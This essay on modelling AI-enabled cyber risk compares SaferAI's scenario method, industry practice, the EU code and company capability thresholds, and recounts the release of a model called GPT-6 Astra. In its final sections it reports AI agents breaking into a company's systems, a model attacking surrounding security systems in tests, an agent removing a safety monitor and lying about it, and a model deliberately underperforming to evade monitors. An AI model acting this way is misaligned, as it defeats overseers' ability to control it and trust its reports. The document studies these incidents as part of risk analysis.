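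| 7 | A leading cyber-capable institution (OC4) | An electricity company with about 500,000 customers | Moving from office computers to control systems and cutting power |
| 8 | A leading cyber-capable institution (OC4) | An electricity company with 7 to 9 million customers | The same kind of attack on a larger grid |
| 9 | The top cyber unit of a leading state (OC5) | A large aerospace and weapons contractor | Stealing designs with malware that keeps rewriting itself |

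The list of scenarios covers a wide range of attackers, but it still depends on the analysts' choices. They merged the infrastructure sectors into four groups before combining targets with actors. The four published groups omit nuclear reactors, dams, and food and agriculture, which are all on the American list of sectors. A reader can find this gap by comparing the groups with that list, which would be much harder if the analysts had started with nine stories.

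The team kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to help attackers, so the nine don't represent cybercrime as a whole. This has little effect on an estimate of the extra damage AI causes, because scenarios that AI doesn't change add nothing to that total. But the selection partly explains any finding that AI raises the risk in most of the nine.

A more serious drawback of favouring common attacks is that it can miss novel ones. Experts suggested to SaferAI that AI could bring together new actors, targets and vectors, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with an AI worm, a program that spreads by itself. Murray and colleagues accept that their selection leans away from such cases. They argue that novel scenarios probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months, but they don't estimate how small. Even an unlikely novel attack could account for much of the expected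 damage this year if it were severe enough.

### Searching from the AI system outwards

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more exhaustive search that starts from the AI system instead of past attacks. Analysts go through the system's "aspects", meaning its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do). They trace how each aspect could lead to harm, working forwards from the aspect and backwards from the harm.

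This search includes hazards that come from a model's competence, such as being very good at breaking into computers, and from its incompetence, such as giving a nurse the wrong dose. Wisakanto and colleagues also consider how harm grows as it spreads, for example when small errors accumulate or when many systems fail for the same reason. Such a search could turn up the worm that attacks self-driving cars even though nobody has recorded one.

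The drawback is the number of scenarios, which Murray and colleagues call "potentially overwhelming". Wisakanto and colleagues keep the work manageable by estimating in broad bands, each spanning one or more orders of magnitude, with six levels of severity from marginal to globally catastrophic. For the probability of a harmful scenario they suggest a short formula:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

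If the three probabilities were 90, 10 and 2 per cent, their product would be 0.18 per cent. SaferAI would divide the last probability into the separate steps of an attack, though researchers disagree about how much this helps. With a fixed budget, analysts can make rough estimates for many scenarios or detailed ones for a few. Rough estimates seem better for identifying what a list has missed, and detailed ones for identifying which safeguard would stop an attack.

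### The arithmetic of one scenario

SaferAI calculates the expected damage from a scenario by multiplying four numbers:

$$\text{damage per year} = N \times F \times P \times D$$

$N$ is the number of actors who try this type of attack, $F$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year, $P$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ is the damage from each success. Suppose that, without AI, 200 ransomware groups each attack five small firms a year, 2 per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim 1 million dollars. The groups then make 1,000 attempts a year, of which 20 succeed, so the baseline damage is 20 million dollars a year.

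Now suppose the groups get access to an AI system. The work becomes easier, so there are 250 groups, and each makes eight attempts. The success rate rises to 3 per cent and the damage to 1.2 million dollars:

$$250 \times 8 \times 0.03 \times 1.2 \text{ million} = 72 \text{ million dollars}$$

None of the four numbers rose by more than 60 per cent, but the damage is 3.6 times as high. A developer that tested only whether AI makes a single attack more likely to succeed would have found an increase of half. (These figures are all invented.)

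The probability of success is calculated from the steps of the attack. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 things attackers do, such as gaining access or moving through a network. They leave out any step whose failure wouldn't ruin the attack. When every remaining step has to work, the probabilities are multiplied. The 2 per cent in the example comes from a 40 per cent chance of getting in, a 25 per cent chance of reaching the important computers and a 20 per cent chance of locking them. Each figure assumes that the step before it succeeded.

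An attacker may have more than one way to complete some steps. If an attacker can try two independent ways in, with 30 and 20 per cent chances of succeeding, the probability that at least one works is $1 - 0.7 \times 0.8$, or 44 per cent. The calculation is different if the attacker can try only one, for example because using both would expose them.

For the baseline, the team used police and government reports, figures from security companies and case studies, and had a security expert review each model. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, SaferAI also falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model before sending them to one of its experts, who objected to all three. This is a sensible check that few forecasters run on their own work, though it involved only one person and three numbers.

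The baseline may already include some help from AI. It is meant to describe attackers whose AI can't solve even the easiest test task in the study, but much of the data covers the two or three years before the study. Murray and colleagues note that in May 2024 GPT-4o could solve 12.5 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, one of their two tests. If criminals were already benefiting from AI, the baseline is too high and the estimated uplift is too low.

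### From test scores to damage

SaferAI connects test scores to damage by asking experts to imagine an AI system that solves a particular test task, and anything easier, more than nine times in ten, but usually fails at anything harder. The experts estimate each number in the scenario for attackers who have that system. Repeating this with harder tasks produces a curve from test performance to risk, so the developer of a new model could read its risk off the curve without assembling another panel.

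The cyber study considered 24 collections of test tasks and used two, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench contains about 40 hacking exercises. BountyBench is built from real software flaws for which companies had paid a reward, and a model has to detect, exploit or patch them. Many of the other collections consisted of multiple-choice questions, which are a poor imitation of an attack, or relied on an AI system to mark the answers.

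Models don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. The best system the team knew of had found five flaws on BountyBench, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st of 47 from easiest to hardest. The team added these ranks to get 113, and treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, whose ranks add up to 105. But the system had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks. The team acknowledges that the procedure is imperfect.

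Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts for the panel, and nine agreed. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay in that range. They worked alone, discussed their answers in an online workshop, and then estimated again. The panel covered only scenario 5, ransomware against small firms, but even so each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates per round.

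The estimates for the other eight scenarios came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model instructed to answer as five different security experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each input from a range of values, as Righetti's simulations did. Each run picks one expert at random and uses only that expert's ranges, to avoid mixing a pessimist's view of one step with an optimist's view of the next. The spread of results shows how uncertain the experts are about the average yearly damage, not how much damage could vary from year to year.

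### What the cyber study found

The study compares the baseline with two levels of AI. The first represents the best systems the team could find scores for in October 2025. The second represents an imagined system that can solve every task in both tests. Later models may be closer to the second level.

With the 2025 systems, the estimated damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was in scenario 1, in which an amateur sends phishing emails and alters invoices. The AI estimators' rationale was that existing models could already write personalised emails and collect information about victims. But neither Cybench nor BountyBench measures those abilities, so the study's test data only weakly support this increase.

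The estimated damage fell in scenarios 6 and 9, which cover ransomware against large firms and espionage against a weapons contractor. It fell partly because the AI estimators predicted that current tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, and partly because of how the estimates were made. The baseline ranges often had a long tail of high values, but the AI estimators tended to replace them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowered the average. The same effect reduced some numbers in other scenarios, so the reported increases there may be too small.

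The estimated damage was again significantly higher with the imagined system than with the 2025 systems. For the attack on a large electricity company, for example, the estimators thought that 2025 models gave no meaningful help with sophisticated break-ins, but that a model able to solve every test task probably would.

AI did not consistently help either weak or strong attackers more, and no single number in the formula accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. Murray and colleagues measured each number's share on a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that are multiplied together. In the invented ransomware example, the rise in attempts from five to eight would account for about 37 per cent of the total increase, more than any other number. In the study itself, attempts per actor were never the largest contributor. The estimators thought a shortage of equipment and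 fear of arrest would hold attackers back.

The ranges are wide and depend heavily on who made the estimates. For scenario 5, the AI estimators' probabilities were on average within 6 per cent of the human panel's, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The formula multiplies these numbers, which widened the gap. In places, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was more than ten times the AI estimators'.

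The study reports each increase with a range covering the middle half of the simulated results. With the human experts' estimates for scenario 5, a minority of very high results raise the average above that range.

The human panel was an imperfect standard too. An expert who disagrees with everyone else should normally be less certain, so the team checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline without it, and another gave the same answer however hard the test task was.

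The method was designed to inform go/no-go decisions, but Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures it has produced so far. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as judging which step of an attack deserves more defence.

### From nine scenarios to a total

Even with better estimates, the nine scenarios wouldn't add up to the total risk. Murray and colleagues would ideally like a single figure for it, but they had to describe each attack in detail before anyone could estimate it, and they say this meant giving up some breadth. Covering much more of the risk in the same detail would take many more models.

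Some of the scenarios also overlap. In scenario 3, criminals steal and sell passwords, and most of the harm comes when a buyer later uses them in a ransomware attack. If the victim is a small firm, the same attack might also count in scenario 5. Adding the figures for the two scenarios would then count some of the damage twice.

Errors can also affect every scenario at once. All nine depend on test scores, so if testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately performs badly, every estimate will be too low. Adding more scenarios that rely on the same scores would not correct this.

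SaferAI lets each scenario represent a larger category instead of summing over all scenarios. Suppose a regulator will tolerate 1 billion dollars a year of ransomware damage, and attacks like those in scenario 5 cause a tenth of it. The limit for that scenario would be 100 million dollars a year, and the developer would have to show that its safeguards keep the damage below that.

Scaling up from one scenario to a whole category works only if AI increases losses across the category at about the same rate. Suppose ransomware costs small firms 10 million dollars a year and everyone else 90 million. If AI doubles the losses of small firms but multiplies the rest by five, the total becomes 470 million. An analyst who modelled only small firms and scaled up the result would expect 200 million.

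An incomplete set of scenarios is still useful, mostly for showing that a model's risk is too high. If the risks from separate scenarios add up to more than the limit and the estimates are sound, the missing scenarios can only raise the total, so the government has a reason to block the model. If they add up to less, the missing scenarios could still push the total over the limit, so anyone using the set to justify a release needs evidence about what it leaves out.

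### Cost and scarce data

The most practical objection is that this takes a lot of work. A single risk model can take experts up to a month part-time. Murray and colleagues also need people who understand both AI and the danger being modelled, and they expect such people to be harder to find in biology than in computer security.

Their replies are partly about saving effort. They don't ask experts to re-estimate a step that already succeeds at least 85 per cent of the time, since AI can't improve it much. Once experts have linked test tasks to damage, the same curve can be applied to other models. Even a diagram without numbers can show which steps of an attack no existing test measures.

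AI estimators would save far more time, and Murray and colleagues hope they will allow analysts to cover many more scenarios. But the large gap between human and AI estimates in scenario 5 is a reason for caution. If a regulator combined one scenario estimated by people with eight estimated by AI, it could mistake differences between the estimators for differences between the attacks. Having human panels estimate two or three more of the nine scenarios would show whether the gap is similar elsewhere.

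The curves can't be reused forever either, because they stop at the hardest task in the test. Once models can solve every task, the experts have to start again with a harder test.

The shortage of data is harder to fix. Attackers rarely describe their failures, victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and published values for the same statistic vary widely. Murray and colleagues therefore ask for ranges instead of single figures and publish their estimates, so that critics can say exactly which number they dispute. They also point out that the nuclear industry has long relied on expert judgement where data were missing.

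SaferAI also wants to check its predictions by recording them before trials that compare people working with and without AI. Security companies' records offer another check. For example, one SaferAI model predicts that each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks once AI can solve every BountyBench task, and that the increase should be large enough for those companies to notice.

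Even a clear result could be hard to interpret. As AI improves, attacks also change for other reasons, and the cyber study doesn't model how defenders would respond. If attacks didn't increase, the prediction might have been wrong, or companies might have used AI to improve their defences.

### What other industries do

Touzet and colleagues compared risk modelling in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five fields combine deterministic and probabilistic analysis. In a deterministic analysis, experts choose a few severe situations, however unlikely, and check whether the system can withstand them. In a probabilistic analysis, they try to list all the credible accidents, sometimes thousands, and estimate the likelihood and harm of each.

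| Industry | Deterministic part | Probabilistic part |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must withstand set accidents, such as a major break in a coolant pipe | The yearly chance of damage to the reactor core, followed by the chance of a radioactive release and the harm to the public |
| Aviation | An aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst point of take-off | A grid that rates hazards by likelihood and severity |
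| Cybersecurity | Scores for how severe a known flaw is, largely ignoring how likely attackers are to use it | Simulations of yearly losses in money |
| Finance | Banks must withstand an imagined severe recession | Estimates of how much a portfolio could lose, such as the loss it should exceed on only 5 per cent of days |
| Submarines | Engineers must give verifiable evidence that the hull will stay watertight | Used selectively, for example for fires in new lithium-ion batteries |

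The nuclear industry shows why a short list of scenarios can be dangerous. In 1975, the US Reactor Safety Study was the first to apply probabilistic methods systematically to whole sequences of failures in a reactor. Four years later, equipment faults and human errors combined to cause the accident at Three Mile Island. Deterministic analysis had struggled to predict accidents of that kind. Probabilistic methods were well suited to modelling them and became considerably more influential after the accident.

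But the comparison also supports the decision-first view. The deterministic part of each industry's work is a small set of scenarios chosen for a particular decision. Nuclear regulators kept their fixed list of accidents after adopting probabilities, and the US Navy still doesn't accept probabilistic estimates when certifying submarines, because nobody can verify them. A representative set therefore seems more like an addition to a few mandatory tests than a replacement.

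Touzet and colleagues recommend the same mixture for AI, with firm guarantees against the worst outcomes. They say those guarantees aren't available yet because developers train an AI model on data and can't fully explain how it works, whereas engineers design a reactor from known physical principles. The model may gain unexpected abilities or find a way around a safety rule, so any fixed list of accidents could soon be incomplete. A representative set has the same problem, and Touzet and colleagues accept that analysts will have to prioritise because they can't foresee every path to harm.

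The comparison describes established practice, but it can't show how much of these industries' safety comes from risk modelling. Reactor engineers can also test pumps and valves to find out how often they fail, while SaferAI has no comparable data for an attacker with a new AI model.

### What the EU code requires

In many of these industries, regulators make risk modelling compulsory. The European Union has taken a step in that direction with its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, names four systemic risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. SaferAI designed its method to apply to all four, but has tested it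 in depth only on cyber offence.

Measure 2.2 of the Code requires developers to write "appropriate" scenarios for every systemic risk they identify. The number of scenarios and their level of detail must also be appropriate, but the Code sets no minimum for either. Measure 3.3 then requires them to model the risk, building on those scenarios and using methods that are at least state of the art. Under Measure 3.4, they must estimate how probable and severe the harm is.

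A developer may give the estimate as a probability distribution, as SaferAI does, or in words such as "moderate" or "critical". The Code's wording could allow one company to simulate nine cyber scenarios and another to write two and give each a verbal rating. Regulators would find it hard to compare the results, and neither company could easily show that its set covered enough of the risk. The phrase "state of the art" may narrow the difference between companies' approaches over time, if methods such as SaferAI's become common enough for a regulator to expect them.

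Measure 4.1 of the Code requires developers to judge both whether each systemic risk is acceptable and whether the overall systemic risk is, which gives them a reason to look at scenarios together. But for the four named risks, they must base this judgement on measurable tiers defined by the model's capabilities. They may include risk estimates in a tier's definition but don't have to. A company could therefore model its scenarios in great detail and still base its final decision on what its AI model can do.

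## The case for deciding on capability thresholds

On the third view, a company that models nine scenarios in detail is right to decide by test scores, even if it may seem to be ignoring its own work. Before release, a developer can give a model a set of hacking tasks and count how many it solves, but it can't find out how many criminals will use the model against hospitals, or how often they will succeed, until the model is on sale. Scenarios still help to explain why a given level of ability is dangerous, but analysts can do that work before there is a model to decide on.

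Repeated measurements also give some warning. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. In this kind of exercise, the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and began planning as if any new model might reach "High", the second-highest level in its safety framework. In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. Crime statistics couldn't have given this warning because they only count attacks that have already happened.

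### From a limit on risk to a limit on ability

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare three things a regulator or company could limit: the computing power used to train a model, the model's capabilities, and the risk itself. Computing power is the easiest to measure but the weakest indicator of harm. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Koessler and colleagues would use such a figure only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They consider a risk threshold the best guide in theory, because risk is what society cares about, but they don't think anyone can estimate risk from AI reliably enough to base decisions on the estimates.

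The risks from AI are hard to estimate because there are few past incidents to learn from, the worst outcomes are rare, and researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. Neither companies nor governments could make a good estimate alone, because companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and about weaknesses in a country's defences.

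Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company first states how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which traces the paths from a capability to a harm, and uses it to look for the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. Ideally the model would include every path. Since that is extremely difficult for a general-purpose technology, they would let companies start with a small number of key scenarios.

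Suppose a company will accept an increase of at most 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a major attack on an electricity grid. Its analysts think that 20 groups try each year and that each has a 0.001 per cent chance of succeeding without AI. They then consider two levels of ability:

- A model that can write malware that escapes detection would triple each group's chance, which adds about 0.04 points to the yearly risk.
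- A model that can find unknown flaws in the grid's control software would raise each group's chance to 0.02 per cent, which adds about 0.38 points.

The limit lies between the two, so the company sets its capability threshold at the ability to find unknown flaws. Safeguards that remove 90% of the added risk would reduce it to about 0.04 points, so the company requires safeguards that effective for any model over the threshold. When a new model arrives, the company only has to test whether the model can find such flaws and whether the safeguards work.

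Capability thresholds still depend on uncertain numbers. If 100 groups try each year instead of 20, the malware-writing model adds about 0.2 points and is already over the limit, but no test of the model would reveal this. Koessler and colleagues' method, like Gekker and colleagues' procedure, does let people debate such numbers before a finished product is waiting for approval.

Setting the limit in advance also creates a temptation to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask different experts about different steps. For a biological attack, one expert might estimate how much AI helps with acquiring a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing it.

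They also don't want a risk estimate alone to settle the matter. A company might keep a capability threshold that appears too lax if the company has good reason to distrust the estimate or if the capability has large benefits. A high risk estimate could instead trigger more tests or a requirement to notify the company's board or a regulator, which would help if a capability threshold turned out to be wrong or out of date.

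### Why the number of scenarios matters

A limit on risk is meaningless until someone says which scenarios it covers. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches. Regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and the blast wave, but later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The number more than tripled, but the total risk allowed rose only from 90 to 100 in a million. Other things being equal, a threshold that covers fewer scenarios should be stricter, because those scenarios make up less of the total risk.

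Koessler and colleagues make this point about risk thresholds, but it also applies to any capability threshold derived from one. In the grid example, suppose the company decides that its limit of 0.1 points must cover attacks on electricity, water, hospitals, railways and banks. Suppose also that AI adds about the same risk in each. Electricity's share of the limit is then 0.02 points. The malware-writing model adds 0.04, so the company has to lower its capability threshold from finding unknown flaws to writing undetectable malware, even though its estimate of the risk to the grid hasn't changed.

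If a company splits one scenario into ten and mistakenly applies the original limit to each, it permits ten times as much risk without appearing to relax the limit.

Gekker and colleagues also prefer capability thresholds, so the first and third views overlap. But they start from the worries of one decision maker, while Koessler and colleagues want companies to derive thresholds from general limits on risk. Those limits may need to cover harm anywhere in the world.

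### Actors and targets in company thresholds

Published thresholds already include some elements of a risk scenario. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collected the cyber thresholds that large developers had published by January 2026. The table paraphrases most of them. A "hardened" target is a well-defended one.

| Threshold | Ability | Actor | Target |
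|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole attacks, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Not stated | "Reasonably hardened" for whole attacks, not stated for flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | The AI system, acting alone or on a general instruction | Many hardened critical systems, or hardened targets |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Greatly improves or automates sophisticated destructive attacks | Not stated | Not stated |
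| Google, level 1 | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amazon, Critical | Helps to find valuable new flaws and automates their use | Someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking | Not stated |
| Microsoft, High | Helps to create and carry out highly disruptive attacks | Low to medium skill | Critical infrastructure, as an example |
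| Microsoft, Critical | Helps to exploit major flaws, or to develop new attack strategies | A low-skilled person, or a well-resourced expert | Hardened, in the expert's case |
| Magic, Critical | Gives a substantial chance of breaking infrastructure, among other conditions | A talented computer science undergraduate with 1 million dollars of computing power | Critical infrastructure |

Whether a model crosses a capability threshold can depend on the assumed actor. A model that explains basic hacking well might greatly help Microsoft's low-skilled attacker but barely help its well-resourced expert. If a company doesn't state the actor, its testers have to choose one. Jackson and colleagues worry that testers who leave out expert attackers will underestimate the danger.

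Some thresholds assume targets that are hard to attack. To reach OpenAI's Critical level, a model must be able to defeat hardened systems, so the ability to lock the records of every poorly defended dental clinic in a country would not be enough. A model with that ability might still reach High, because one route to that level doesn't require a well-defended target.

None of these thresholds includes a period over which to count harm. Magic does specify three months, but that is how long its undergraduate attacker works. Testing whether a model has an ability on a given day doesn't require a period for counting harm, but the reasoning behind the threshold does, because nobody can calculate Google's "additional expected harm" without knowing whether it means harm in one year or ten.

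The table also may not match the companies' current policies. The Anthropic wording comes from an older version of its policy, and the other companies may have revised theirs since January. OpenAI's levels come from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the company was still using the same Critical wording in September 2026. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework by August, as its models approached or reached levels that it had mostly imagined in 2023.

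### Meta starts from the outcome

Meta's framework, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, begins with outcomes the company wants to prevent. For each outcome, Meta publishes a threat scenario and the abilities that would make it possible. One outcome is the automated takeover of a company-sized network protected by best security practices. In the scenario, an AI system gets into a fully patched network, finds sensitive data and either steals it or holds it to ransom. The enabling ability is solving difficult capture-the-flag exercises as reliably as a professional.

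Another scenario involves finding and exploiting flaws in popular software that a team of human experts would need a month or more to find. A third involves long-running frauds such as "pig butchering", in which a swindler spends weeks gaining a victim's trust before taking their money. Jackson and colleagues report that Meta thinks thresholds based on outcomes are more "precise and durable" than those based on capabilities.

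These are still incomplete scenarios by Gekker and colleagues' definition, because they include a target and a method but not an attacker or an expected number of attacks in a given period. Their advantage is that a reader can challenge the link between the test and the harm. A critic could point out, for example, that capture-the-flag exercises don't have security staff watching for intruders, so a professional-level score may not mean that the model could take over a company's network.

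OpenAI's approach differs less from Meta's than it first appears, because a model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold by carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, which is close to one of Meta's outcomes. A scenario has less to explain when the ability in a threshold is closer to a complete attack.

### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model at launch, is an example of such a decision. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It based this on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all agentic use of the model for dangerous actions.

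By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes some of the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, Astra also took control of a computer through a hardened browser when the browser opened a web page, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

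OpenAI still had to judge whether this evidence met the threshold. The threshold requires unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems, and the published examples mostly involve browsers and one operating system. But OpenAI did not need to estimate how many criminals would want to use Astra, or what they would attack.

OpenAI then released the model with restrictions. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations received Astra first, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days. OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers and planned to extend them later through Daybreak, its programme for security specialists. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, users at launch could ask for defensive help such as checking code for security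 problems, but safeguards blocked the creation of exploits.

OpenAI shared the model with others even though it had reached the top level. In November, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that the company had released a second Critical model, built specifically to find and exploit flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI said that its researchers had used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which its makers had begun to fix. This defensive use is a reason to restrict a dangerous ability instead of banning it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the restrictions would also prevent some legitimate work by defenders.

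OpenAI used scenarios again when it chose the safeguards. It considered that a malicious person might use Astra to cause harm, and that Astra might cause harm by taking actions nobody had authorised. To guard against malicious users, it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added systems that detect misuse. To guard against unauthorised actions, it added monitors that check the model's reasoning and can stop a task.

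OpenAI concluded that these protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it didn't put a number on that risk. When it tested attempts to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. At Astra's refusal rate, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have about a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. The other protections should lower that chance by an amount that depends on who the attacker is and how persistent they are. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on version 2, had already objected that the company didn't say how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

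So the capability threshold settled whether Astra needed stronger safeguards. It could not settle whether the safeguards were strong enough.

### When ability is a poor guide to risk

SaferAI's main objection is that a capability is a source of risk rather than the risk itself. Koessler and colleagues accept this and call capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk, adding that they can lead companies to overstate or understate it. Companies that ask only whether a capability could cause a disaster, and not how likely that is, may set their thresholds too low and restrict models that few people would misuse.

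The risk from a model already on sale can also rise without any change in its test scores, for example if a new criminal group forms. Defenders of thresholds can best reply that companies can review their thresholds regularly and use risk estimates as a second check. They then concede some of SaferAI's case, because somebody has to keep the scenarios up to date.

The objection is harder to answer when the AI system is the actor, because the risk then depends on what the system tends to do as well as what it can do. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later built a simulation to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56 per cent of runs. Astra never did, even though OpenAI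 rates its cyber ability a level higher.

One test can't establish that Astra is the safer of the two, because the models could behave differently in other situations. *The Vanguard USA* reports that in October OpenAI disclosed a case in which an Astra agent removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it. But the test result shows that ranking models by ability can give a different order from ranking them by how often they misbehave.

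Measuring ability is also less straightforward than the argument for thresholds requires. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitors, the model could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without them noticing. Astra's high scores put it at the top level anyway, but undetected underperformance is a greater danger with a later model that appears to fall just below a threshold.

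OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed a measure even less tied to any scenario. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that he wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). On OpenAI's own data, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and Pachocki links values below 0.8 to major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics.

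Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to particular tasks, though a single number would be convenient for comparing companies. Letting a model reason at length before answering also makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. Perplexity has the same weakness as computing power in Koessler and colleagues' comparison. It could indicate that a model deserves a closer look, but not whether the model endangers a clinic or a power station.

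### How well the evidence supports the thresholds

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, agree that capability tests will remain important, but they argue that companies don't tie thresholds closely enough to evidence about real attacks. Many thresholds focus on spectacular new abilities, such as defeating a fully patched network, while AI may do more damage sooner by improving ordinary crimes.

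Phishing is their main example. An AI system can write convincing emails, adapt them to each victim and send far more of them, all without finding an unknown software flaw. In the cyber study by Murray, Quarks and colleagues, the largest estimated proportional increase was also for an amateur using phishing. A developer could respond by adding a threshold for fraud, and Meta's scam scenario is a step in that direction.

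Another problem is that developers use words such as "meaningful" and "material" without defining them, so two people could read the same test results and disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold. Some developers have tried using numbers instead. Magic's threshold includes a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks, and OpenAI suggested in an early version of its framework that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on important hacking tasks. OpenAI later removed that figure, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why.

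Numerical thresholds can also mislead. If OpenAI had defined Critical as 90 per cent on ExploitBench, a model could have met the threshold by memorising answers. OpenAI avoided this with Astra by building a new test and consulting experts, which a purely numerical rule would have given it less freedom to do. A threshold probably needs a number for each test and a written description of what the number is meant to measure.

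Jackson and colleagues also criticise developers for comparing new models with existing AI systems. If each of five successive models raises the risk by 20 per cent over the one before, every step looks modest, but the final risk is about two and a half times the original. Koessler and colleagues see a related danger in including rivals' future models in the comparison, because each company could then justify behaving recklessly by saying that the others will. Meta's comparison with the black-market price of criminal services partly avoids the problem, though AI could lower that price too. Comparing every model with conditions at the same fixed date would be more reliable.

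Their last major criticism is that a threshold treats a model as safe on one side of a line and dangerous on the other. They would use a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain facts in which each link shows how one fact changes the probability of another. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a model can write emails that fool most readers. Analysts think phishing losses have a 30 per cent chance of doubling if it can, and a 5 per cent chance if it can't. The overall probability is:

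$$0.6 \times 30\% + 0.4 \times 5\% = 20\%$$

If a trial then shows that the model can write such emails, the figure rises to 30 per cent (these numbers are invented). Jackson and colleagues' own phishing example also includes how easily defenders can prevent attacks and recover from them. The method makes the assumptions visible and lets analysts update them, but, like SaferAI's, it needs scarce data.

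A government would still have to decide whether 20 or 30 per cent was too much. Jackson and colleagues accept that this is a question for society, which statistics can't answer. A company can also allow for uncertainty without a network. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra when it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, more than three weeks before it was confident that it had.

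If scenarios stay in the background and justify the thresholds, outsiders need to be able to check that justification. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent.

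The review covers risk modelling in its section on identifying risks, where the median score was 16 per cent. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored only 47 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies use phrases such as "as appropriate" for major actions like pausing development, which makes it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will do when a model crosses a threshold.

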